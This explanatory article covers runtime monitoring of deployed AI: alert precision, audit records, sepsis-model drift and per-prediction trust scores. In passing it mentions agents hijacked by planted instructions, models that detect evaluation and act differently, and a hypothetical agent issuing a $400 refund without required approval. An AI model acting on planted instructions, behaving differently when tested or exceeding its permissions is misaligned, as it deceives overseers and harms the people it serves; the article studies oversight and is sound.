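# Runtime monitoring and trust scoring for deployed AI systems

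## What it means to watch, score and record a deployed AI system

Runtime monitoring means measuring or judging an AI system's behaviour while it runs, or soon afterwards, so that someone can act on the result. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use it on deployed systems, such as a model that predicts which patients will fall ill, a program that decides loan applications or a software agent that answers customers. Many also score how far they can trust a system, log its individual decisions, and keep records that an outsider can check. These practices use much of the same data but serve different readers, and evidence that is good enough for one reader is often useless to another.

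Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a database or a browser. Each run can leave a trace, a step-by-step record of model calls, tool calls, results and timings. Engineers read traces to find faults, and many monitors take them as input.

### One wrong refund

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle returns, and a customer sends back a $40 kettle from a $400 order. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, calls the payment tool to refund the full $400, and writes the customer a polite message. The shop requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above $200, but no supervisor approved this one. Nothing crashes and no error message appears. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) calls a run like this a silent failure.

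The refund leaves four artefacts behind it.

| Artefact | Who reads it | When | The reader's question | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's alert | The operator on duty | Seconds or minutes later | Does this run need attention now? | Hold the payment, or dismiss the alert |
| Changed trust score | The team that sets the agent's permissions | Before the agent's next tasks | How much should this agent do unsupervised? | A lower refund limit |
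| Decision log | A complaints handler or an engineer | Days or weeks later | Why did this refund come to $400? | Recover $360 and correct the fault |
| Audit record | An outside auditor, a regulator or a court | Months or years later | What happened, under whose authority, and is the record genuine? | A finding on compliance and responsibility |

The alert comes from an anomaly detector, software that flags inputs, outputs or actions that depart from a model of normal behaviour. A refund of ten times the item's price is unusual, so the run gets a high score and the operator sees the run number, the score and perhaps a reason. That is enough to justify holding a payment for ten minutes, but it does not establish that anything went wrong. A customer who returned a whole $400 order while the shop's item list was out of date would set off the same alert.

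The shop also keeps a trust score for the agent, a number meant to measure how far people can rely on it. Designers compute such scores in several ways, and "trust score" can also mean a rating of a single prediction, which is calculated differently. If the operator confirms the mistake, the score drops from 0.91 to 0.84, and under the shop's rules the agent may then refund no more than $50 on its own. The score sums up the agent's past runs, so nobody could trace 0.84 back to the kettle or learn from it whether the customer still has the money.

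That requires the decision log, which records a single decision's inputs, the versions of the model and the rules, the output and any human intervention. Here it shows that the order tool returned both an item price and an order total, that the agent passed the total to the payment tool, which version of the returns policy applied, and that the approval field is empty. A trace may contain both prices among its thousands of lines, but it will often lack the policy version and the approval. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, attributes this gap to the way firms build their systems. Machine-learning tools log the model's output, policy engines log the rules, and other software logs the health of the servers, but nothing links these records when a decision is made. He compared more than 25 logging formats and found none that covered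 everything he was looking for, though this count should be treated with some caution because he was arguing for his own format.

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) describes what an inquiry looks like without such a log. A reviewer asks why a firm's system ranked one complaint as low priority. The firm can hand over an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no timestamped record linking the input, the system's output, any human review and the final routing, so the reviewer has to infer what happened.

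### When a log is enough for an auditor

An organisation keeps an audit record so that someone outside the operating team can establish what happened and under whose authority. Much of its content may come from the decision log, but an audit record has to meet extra requirements because of who reads it. The complaints handler works for the shop and can ask a colleague about an empty field, while an outside auditor has only the records that survive and may have reason to doubt the people who kept them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running many agents together, treats an audit record as evidence with its own rules on retention, access, integrity and accountability, and treats ordinary logs as raw output. Integrity usually means that the record is tamper-evident, so a reader can detect a later change, though the protection may not prevent one.

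*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor has to find out: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. It also shows how a gap in the record can prevent an auditor from answering these questions. If the shop's records have no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell a refund that nobody approved from one that a supervisor approved by telephone. The auditor therefore cannot determine whether any of the agent's refunds complied with the $200 rule, and logging more events without that field will not help.

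*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the step from "we have a log" to "we have the evidence" the "container fallacy". The better test is evidence sufficiency, meaning whether the surviving records answer a particular question about a particular decision. For *DEMM-Bench* (2026), Solozobov built 64 artificial cases and damaged the records in controlled ways. A simple check that passed a case whenever a trace existed overstated the evidence in 75% of them. He wrote both the cases and the rules for the right answers, so the figure shows how badly the check can do but is weak evidence of how often real firms make the mistake.

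Sellers and researchers use several labels for records that supposedly meet the higher bar. Confident AI, a vendor of monitoring tools, advertises "governance-grade observability". Solozobov lists "audit-grade logging" among his keywords. NHI Management Group, an industry group, prefers "evidence-grade" and acknowledges that no single standard defines it. "Governance-grade" likewise describes an aim, and no one can certify a record against it. In a draft proposing a common log format for agents, Sharif complains that no standard specifies how agents' makers should implement logging, although EU law already requires high-risk systems to be capable of it.

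### Why testing before release falls short

The shop presumably tested its agent before giving it access to the payment tool. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why such tests miss so much. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. An AI system can also respond differently to the same input, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. And some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

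Rare errors are even harder to catch in testing. If the kettle error occurs in one run out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of showing it, but a shop that handles millions of returns will see it regularly.

Rao and colleagues define post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. They restrict the subject to the AI system and the components it interacts with directly, and leave out wider measurements such as how many firms adopt AI. The definition is still broad enough to include both a yearly customer survey and an alarm that sounds within a second. Runtime monitoring is the narrower part in which measurements reach the right person soon enough to act on them.

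Developers monitored released software before they monitored deployed AI systems. By 2008 they were settling on DevOps, which combines software development with operations and builds automated checks into the whole process. MLOps later extended this approach to conventional machine-learning models, and firms have since proposed "LLMOps" for language models and "AgentOps" for agents. According to Rao and colleagues, the older tools cover only a small part of what the newer systems need.

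The report sorts monitoring into six categories, each with its own question. The refund agent gives all six something to measure:

- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended? The shop could track how many refunds match the price of the returned item.
- **Operational:** does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? Here the measure might be how often the payment tool fails to respond.
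- **Human factors:** is it transparent to humans and high in quality? Customers may or may not understand why they got the sum they did.
- **Security:** is it secure against attacks and misuse? Some customers will try to talk the agent into refunds they are not due.
- **Compliance:** does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? An obvious check is whether every refund above $200 carries an approval.
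- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing? One could ask whether wrongful refusals fall more heavily on some groups than others.

The kettle belongs under functionality and compliance at once, and the authors acknowledge that the categories overlap.

The team drafted the list's categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models that sorted the abstracts. It then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, revised the categories in response to participants' comments, and extended the reading to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The report gives total attendance as over 250, though its figures for the individual workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report is therefore useful for learning what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how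 common any of the problems is or how much damage each one does.

Participants said they had no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Others could not say what they should measure. Many deployed systems also lack "ground truth", a reliable set of correct answers to compare the outputs with, so a firm may see its system change without being able to tell whether it has got worse. Logs are scattered across machines and services, which gives some independent support to Solozobov's complaint.

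One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". This may be the most practical of the gaps, and a better detector would not close it. In the shop, there would be an alert about a $400 refund, but nobody would have the job or the authority to recover the money.

Another participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and the report leaves the question open. The refund example suggests that the operator needs a quick signal and can tolerate a wrong one, because a held payment is easy to release, while the auditor can wait for months but needs a record that will be credible if someone disputes it. Nian and colleagues make a similar distinction, defining auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

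### Why most alerts can be wrong

The number of wrong signals the operator has to tolerate depends on the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alert. Naagarajan and Streif tested monitors on customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. Their own monitor measures how far the agent's internal state at each step is from the average over known successful runs, and scores the whole run by its most unusual step. They set the threshold at the score that 10% of successful runs exceed, so they decided beforehand what share of successful runs they were willing to flag.

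A flagged bad run is a true positive, and a flagged harmless run is a false positive. The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, or at best leaves one unchanged. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test for AI models that watch other models for misbehaviour, reports a "miss rate", the share of bad runs that the monitor does not flag, and a "false alarm rate", which is the false positive rate. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, is what the operator experiences.

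Suppose the shop's agent completes 10 million runs, of which 100 are bad. The monitor catches 95% of the bad runs and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All runs | about 10,095 | about 9,989,905 | 10,000,000 |

Of about 10,095 alerts, 95 are right, which is a precision of 0.94%, or roughly one alert in 106. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes 841 hours, or about 21 working weeks. The monitor is still worth having, since a reviewer who picked runs at random would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one bad one. But it would be unwise for the shop to let the monitor block refunds by itself, because the monitor would stop some 10,000 legitimate payments to prevent 95 bad ones. Cutting the agent's trust score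 at every alert would be just as unwise.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. Write π for the share of runs that are bad, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When π is tiny, harmless runs cause most of the alerts unless the false positive rate is tiny too. For half of the shop's alerts to be right, with the monitor still catching 95 bad runs, the monitor could flag only about one harmless run in 105,000.

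This is often hard to see in published test results, because testers fill their test sets with bad runs. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents (a hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads). Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then tested their own detectors and calculated how these would perform if attacks were rarer. One detector scored 0.879 on a standard measure of ranking, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen attacked run above a randomly chosen harmless one about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs, its precision would be 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

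Precision also depends on the kind of harmless run. The same detector's precision at 2% was 0.117 when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 0.039 when all were hard cases that it tended to mistake for attacks. For the shop, the hard cases are customers who really do return everything they bought. The arithmetic will carry over to a real business, but the exact figures will not, because the traces in this experiment were synthetic.

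A test set with many failures can make a monitor look more precise than it would be in deployment. In Naagarajan and Streif's corpus, 596 of the 660 runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have had a precision of 0.90. When they recalculated for more realistic conditions, with their own detector flagging 10% of good runs, precision was 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do. They conclude that a monitor of this kind should rank runs for human review, not replace the reviewer. The shop's staff might read the 500 most suspicious runs each week and leave the rest. It is hard to say whether the kettle refund would be near the top. Most failures in the corpus were runs in which the agent gave up early, and they caution that subtle harmful actions, such as a wrong refund, may need different signals.

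They also warn that a detector that needs little enough compute to run on everything could help a firm find its failed runs and quietly drop them. They therefore want all alerts kept in the audit trail, so that filtering or deleting one leaves a record. An auditor who examines the kettle a year later could then see whether the monitor flagged the run and, if it did, who dismissed the alert.

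## Detecting drift in a hospital's sepsis prediction model

The shop's monitor checked one run at a time. A hospital that uses a prediction model also has to watch for drift, a change over time in the model's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between its inputs and the right answers. The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful case because researchers have evaluated it repeatedly and published their results. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model computes a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

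### A weak model, then a surge of alerts

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) retrospectively evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7%). With the alert threshold set at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It correctly flagged the other 843, a precision of 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

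The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, was 0.63, while random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor had already spotted. Singh thinks Epic's definition of sepsis is too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, though he does not call its analysis wrong.

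None of this was drift, and a monitor that compares this month with last month won't detect that a model has performed poorly from the start. A hospital therefore needs to check the model against its own patients' outcomes before it starts monitoring for change.

In spring 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

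The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been right. The counts show that nurses had more alerts to handle, but not whether the model had got worse.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems that had each tuned it. The new version beat the original at every site, but its performance varied widely between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12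 hours. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old one.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the untuned version silently at three hospitals around Boston, so that no clinician saw the scores. The usual way to measure accuracy uses one score per hospital stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. Choosing the score this way requires knowing who later developed sepsis and when, which clinicians cannot know at the time. The AUC was 0.86 by this method, but 0.62 when the researchers evaluated the model's predictions hour by hour.

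| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues, Michigan | Original | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four systems | Original | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Same study and patients | Revised, tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per patient | Revised, untuned | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Same study, per prediction | Revised, untuned | 0.62 | 4% |

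The last two rows describe the same model, patients and period. A hospital that changed its calculation method from one year to the next could easily mistake the difference for drift.

The two 2026 studies also differ on muting, or suppressing further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend it because it reduces the number of alerts, though they found that precision stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53. They attribute this to patients who later develop sepsis but often set off a false alert early on, which mutes the later, useful one. Tuning might improve the AUC, but a hospital that mutes alerts should probably measure accuracy with muting switched on.

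### What can drift

**Input drift** is a change in the patients or in the data staff record about them, such as the disappearance of elective surgery patients in 2020.

**Output drift** is a change in the model's scores or alerts. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes a hospital where alerts for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury became slightly more frequent over the years, although the AUC and the share of patients with each condition stayed about the same. False alerts increased, probably because patients' records contained a growing number of observations. This increase did not occur at a second hospital. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so it can stay the same while every score gradually rises and more patients cross the alert threshold.

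**Concept drift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so that patients with the same recorded data face a different risk than before. For example, a fever and a fast pulse that usually meant bacterial sepsis in 2019 could more often have meant a viral infection in 2020.

The three kinds of drift often occur together, and their combined effect can be large enough to affect patient care. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as synonyms in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025). This is imprecise, because a monitor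 that detects input drift can miss concept drift entirely.

### Three tests for change

A two-sample test compares a reference sample, such as last year's patients, with a recent one. The analyst measures how much the samples differ, then pools the patients and splits them at random into two new groups perhaps 1,000 times, measuring the difference each time. If only ten of the random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

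Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, applied such a test to a model that predicts death within two weeks, using data from seven Toronto hospitals. They first used a trained model to reduce each patient's 91 measurements to a few numbers. Their test, the maximum mean discrepancy, then checks whether patients resemble others in their own sample more than those in the other sample. It detected changes in how often one hospital ran two blood tests. After one of these changes, the mortality model's AUC for patients with digestive diseases was 0.16 lower. The test detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded a third blood test. It also detected none for the pandemic as a whole, but a 14-day rolling window revealed one in April 2020.

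Large samples create the opposite problem because a test can detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites a study of supply-chain models in which all such tests gave highly significant results, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

A control chart tracks one number over time and raises an alarm when that number leaves a band set during a stable period. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the daily share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, and the weekly figures had a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. An upper limit three standard deviations above the average would be 10.3%. The share was 9.4% in the week of the first case and 10.6% in the next, so the chart would have raised an alarm two weeks before the share reached 21%.

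In the week of that alarm, the hospitals generated 911 alerts a day, which was quite normal. The share had risen because other patients had gone. A chart of the number of alerts would have reacted two weeks later, when the count passed its own limit of 1,047. (No hospital could have drawn either chart at the time, since the figures pool 24 hospitals and line them up by the date of the first case.)

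A slow drift can stay inside the band for months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up each week's excess over the average, minus a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it would go negative. If the share of patients with alerts settled at 9.8%, which is 0.8 points above the average, and the allowance were 0.2 points, the total would grow by 0.6 points a week and pass a limit of 2 points in the fourth week.

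The population stability index (PSI) compares two distributions bin by bin. With p as a bin's share of patients before and q as its share now,

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q).

Suppose 80% of patients used to have low scores and 20% high ones, and the split is now 60/40. The low bin contributes 0.2 × ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.0575, and the high bin contributes −0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or 0.1386. The total is about 0.196.

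A monitor with the usual cut-off of 0.2 would not raise an alert, even though the share of high-scoring patients had doubled. Solozobov describes 0.2 as an industry heuristic. He raised it to 0.25 for his own work on loans and calls that an engineering choice. Neither value is based on a chosen false-alarm rate or a measure of harm.

A fixed cut-off also doesn't adjust for sample size. If nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of roughly (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins and n and m are the sample sizes. With ten bins and 100 patients in each sample, the average is 0.18, and about a third of comparisons would exceed 0.2. With 100,000 patients in each, the average is 0.00018, and a change far too large to be due to chance could still fall below the cut-off.

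The PSI also depends on the choice of bins. Sorting the 2020 patients only by whether they had an alert gives a PSI of about 0.10 for the surge at the 24 hospitals. That is half the customary cut-off, even though Michigan switched its alerts off during the same period. Splitting the two bins further could raise the PSI but not lower it.

### Why accuracy is hard to measure

Comparing the scores with patients' outcomes can't easily replace these tests. For some systems the outcomes come too late. A lender may wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower defaults, according to Solozobov. Sepsis becomes apparent within days, but doctors are often unsure about it while it is developing, and researchers have to infer it afterwards from the records. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted an infection only if the patient had a culture taken and received antibiotics, so their cases omit septic patients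 who weren't treated. They also had to exclude patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable then, and this removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

A harder problem is that the more illness doctors prevent by acting on the model's alerts, the less accurate the model appears. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will fall seriously ill if nobody intervenes. The model raises 100 alerts, 30 of them for patients in this group, and doctors prevent the illness in 15 of those 30. The records will then show 15 ill patients among the 100 who triggered alerts and 20 among everyone else. The model's precision will appear to be 15% instead of 30%, and it will seem to have caught 43% of cases (15 of 35) instead of 60%.

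Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. They estimate how many illnesses the extra treatment prevented and add them back:

true precision = observed precision + (illnesses prevented ÷ number of alerts).

In the example, this is 0.15 + 15/100 = 0.30. The correction worked well in their simulations, but it needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. No one can verify from the data that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. The correction also covers only models that make one prediction per patient or visit, whereas the sepsis model makes one every 15 minutes.

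A hospital could instead withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on that group. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically difficult because once staff rely on the alerts, patients without them may be at risk.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition researchers use to count sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They consider a large effect less likely, because sepsis rates stayed at historical levels and the new version replaced an older one that was already sending alerts. Still, a hospital that sees its measured accuracy move by a few points may not know whether the measurement is too high or too low.

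### Monitoring without outcomes

Solozobov tested how much a monitor can detect without outcomes. He used 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018 from Lending Club, a US lender. He trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and ran four monitors on each later year: the PSI of the borrowers' data, the PSI of the model's scores, and two measures of how confident the predictions were. He then altered copies of the data in three ways. The first added random noise to borrowers' income and debt figures. The second added the same noise and reversed up to 20% of the outcomes, so that a repaid loan could count as a default. The third reversed only outcomes, up to 25% of them.

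The noise raised the PSI of the borrowers' data by as much as 1.84 and that of the scores by as much as 0.92. Reversing outcomes had no effect on any monitor in any year, with or without the noise, because the monitors don't use outcome data. Solozobov presents this result as a check on his software. In a hospital, a monitor of inputs and scores likewise could not detect that the same symptoms had begun to lead to sepsis twice as often, if nothing else about the patients changed.

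Even in the unaltered data, borrowers and lending standards changed so much that Solozobov's combined severity rating reached "critical" in 2011, and all four monitors triggered every year from 2012. From then on, the rating was the same for altered and unaltered data. The individual readings still differed, but he could see this only because he had both copies of the data, whereas a lender would have only one. He notes that leaving a 2008 model in place for a decade is a stress test that differs from normal practice.

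His results show that a rating can depend heavily on the choice of cut-off. The rating jumped from "low" to "critical" in 2011 because one confidence measure was 0.152, just above its limit of 0.15. The PSI of the scores that year was 0.243, above the usual cut-off of 0.2 but below his cut-off of 0.25. The study shows that the monitors detect added noise, but not how much worse the loan decisions became, because he did not use the model's accuracy as a measure. He advises firms to audit a sample of real outcomes from time to time, or to run a rival model alongside the first.

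### What the FDA is doing

The FDA is still gathering views on how to monitor medical AI in use. Its 2025 request for comment acknowledged that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how firms respond when performance declines. It stressed that the document was not guidance. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for surveillance after release.

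Regulatory activity on AI devices picked up in the second half of 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which covered monitoring after release among other topics. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal 2027. On December 3, ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) had reported in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the monitoring framework. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

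### What a drift alarm is evidence of

Michigan had someone with that authority in April 2020, and pausing the alerts was a reasonable response to a surge across whole wards. A hospital that gets a drift alarm might also move the threshold, retune the model, or have doctors review 200 recent charts to check whether accuracy has fallen. All of these decisions concern a population of patients, as does the evidence from the alarm.

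Suppose a woman develops sepsis that week after the model gave her a low score, and her family asks whether the model failed her. The alarm doesn't show whether it did. The alarm went off because the mix of patients had changed, and the model may have handled her data exactly as it would have a year earlier. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan before the pandemic, so she could just as easily have received a low score in a week with no alarm. To answer the family, the hospital would need her scores, the data behind them and the times when staff saw them.

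## Scoring whether a single prediction can be trusted

A drift alarm concerns a whole population, but a doctor has to decide whether to rely on the prediction for one patient. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed a number for this decision called the trust score, and the term's use for single predictions comes from that paper. The score applies to classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes.

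Most classifiers output a confidence score with each prediction. Jiang and colleagues argue that these scores are often poor estimates of the chance of being right, and that a prediction with higher confidence isn't always more likely to be correct. Instead of using the scores, their method compares the classifier's prediction with labelled examples, such as the training data.

### How the trust score works

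Suppose a laboratory uses a classifier to sort blood samples into "bacterial infection", "viral infection" and "no infection", and still has the labelled samples used to train the classifier.

The software first removes outliers from the training data. For each training sample, it measures the smallest radius that takes in ten samples of the same class, which is larger for more isolated samples. It then drops a chosen share of each class, α, starting with the most isolated samples. If α is 5% and there are 1,000 bacterial samples, it drops 50. Without this step, a viral sample mislabelled as bacterial could sit among the other viral samples and make a wrong prediction of "bacterial" look well supported.

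For each new sample, the software then finds the nearest remaining example of every class and calculates

trust score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one ÷ distance to the predicted class.

Say the classifier predicts "bacterial" for a sample that lies 2 units from the nearest bacterial example, 6 from the nearest viral one and 9 from the nearest uninfected one. The score is 6/2 = 3, because the closest alternative is three times as far away as the predicted class. For a second sample, also predicted "bacterial", the nearest bacterial example is 4 units away and the nearest viral one is 2, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one, which is a good reason for a person to look at the sample.

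The units can be raw test values or the numbers inside a neural network's layers, and the choice can change the score.

### Good results on small data, weak ones on images

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five standard datasets from the University of California, Irvine, each with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. They ranked the test examples by score, then checked how many of the top-ranked predictions were right and how many of the bottom-ranked ones were wrong. The trust score did better than the model's confidence across these datasets and models. It also beat a simpler distance ratio that doesn't use the classifier's prediction. But on a dataset of handwritten digits, its advantage over the model's confidence shrank as they trained the network to be more accurate.

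The results were much weaker for larger image collections, where the trust score gave little or no improvement over the network's confidence. The team used networks that were 99% accurate on handwritten digits, 95% on photographed house numbers, 94% on pictures in ten categories and 70% on pictures in a hundred categories. The team calls the hundred-category test "essentially a negative result".

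Distances tend to be less informative when each input consists of thousands of numbers, but this can't fully explain the result, because the team measured distances in the networks' late layers and in one variant compressed these to 20 numbers. Those layers may already contain most of what the network's confidence reflects, which would leave the trust score little to add. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) later combined the classifier's output with the input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class.

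### What the theorem guarantees

The 2018 paper also contains a theorem, which guarantees less than the name "trust score" suggests. With enough training data, a high score means that the classifier very probably agrees with the "Bayes-optimal" classifier, an ideal one that always picks the most probable class for a given input. A low score means that the two very probably disagree.

Even the ideal classifier makes mistakes. If 70% of samples with certain readings are viral and 30% are bacterial, it answers "viral" every time and is wrong 30% of the time. A high trust score on such a sample would not make "viral" more likely to be true. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem can identify unreasonable decisions but does not guarantee that the score predicts errors.

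The theorem also assumes that each class forms well-defined dense regions, on or near a surface that may have far fewer dimensions than the data, and that the filter removes a larger share of points than the share that is noise. The most demanding assumption is that whenever a sample is closer to one class than to another by more than some margin γ, the closer class is also the more probable one. If γ were 0.2 and the training set were enormous, scores below 0.8 would imply disagreement with the ideal classifier, scores above 1.25 would imply agreement, and scores in between would be inconclusive. A laboratory won't usually know its γ, so it still has to test the score on labelled samples.

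### Unfamiliar inputs and the option to abstain

Suppose a contaminated sample lies 200 units from the nearest bacterial example and 600 from the nearest viral one. The classifier predicts "bacterial" and the trust score is again 3, although the sample resembles nothing in the training data. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs like this one. A simple detector would flag the sample because 200 units is a huge distance, whatever the ratio. The same detector would pass a sample 2 units from both the nearest bacterial and the nearest viral example, because that sample is familiar, but its trust score of 1 shows that either label is plausible. A laboratory may therefore want to use both checks.

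Selective prediction uses a score to decide when the system should abstain. The operator sets a threshold, accepts predictions that score above it and sends the rest to a person. Performance is measured by coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers, and by the error rate among those answers.

Suppose the classifier would get 100 of 1,000 samples wrong. With one threshold, it answers 800 and gets 24 of them wrong, so coverage is 80% and the error rate is 3%. A technician reviews the other 200, including the 76 other samples the classifier would have got wrong. A stricter threshold might leave 500 answers with five mistakes, cutting the error rate to 1% but giving the technician 500 samples to review. Jiang and colleagues let the user choose the threshold. Many other methods train the classifier and its rule for abstaining together, whereas the trust score works with a classifier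 that is already trained, even one whose internals nobody can inspect.

### Calibration

A trust score can be 3, so it is not a probability. A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the predictions are right. For example, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct.

Suppose a classifier gives 90% confidence to 100 predictions, of which 70 are right, and 60% confidence to another 100, of which 60 are right. The 60% figure is calibrated and the 90% figure is 20 points too high, for an average gap of 10 points. The laboratory could correct this by reading "90%" as "70%". The first group would still rank above the second, so the technician would review the same samples first. Calibration methods typically leave the ranking unchanged, at least when there are two classes, so Jiang and colleagues did not compare their score with them.

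Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking of predictions either. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help reviewers choose which cases to check.

### Confidence estimates for language models

A language model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes, so the 2018 formula does not apply directly. Researchers mostly use one of three other signals.

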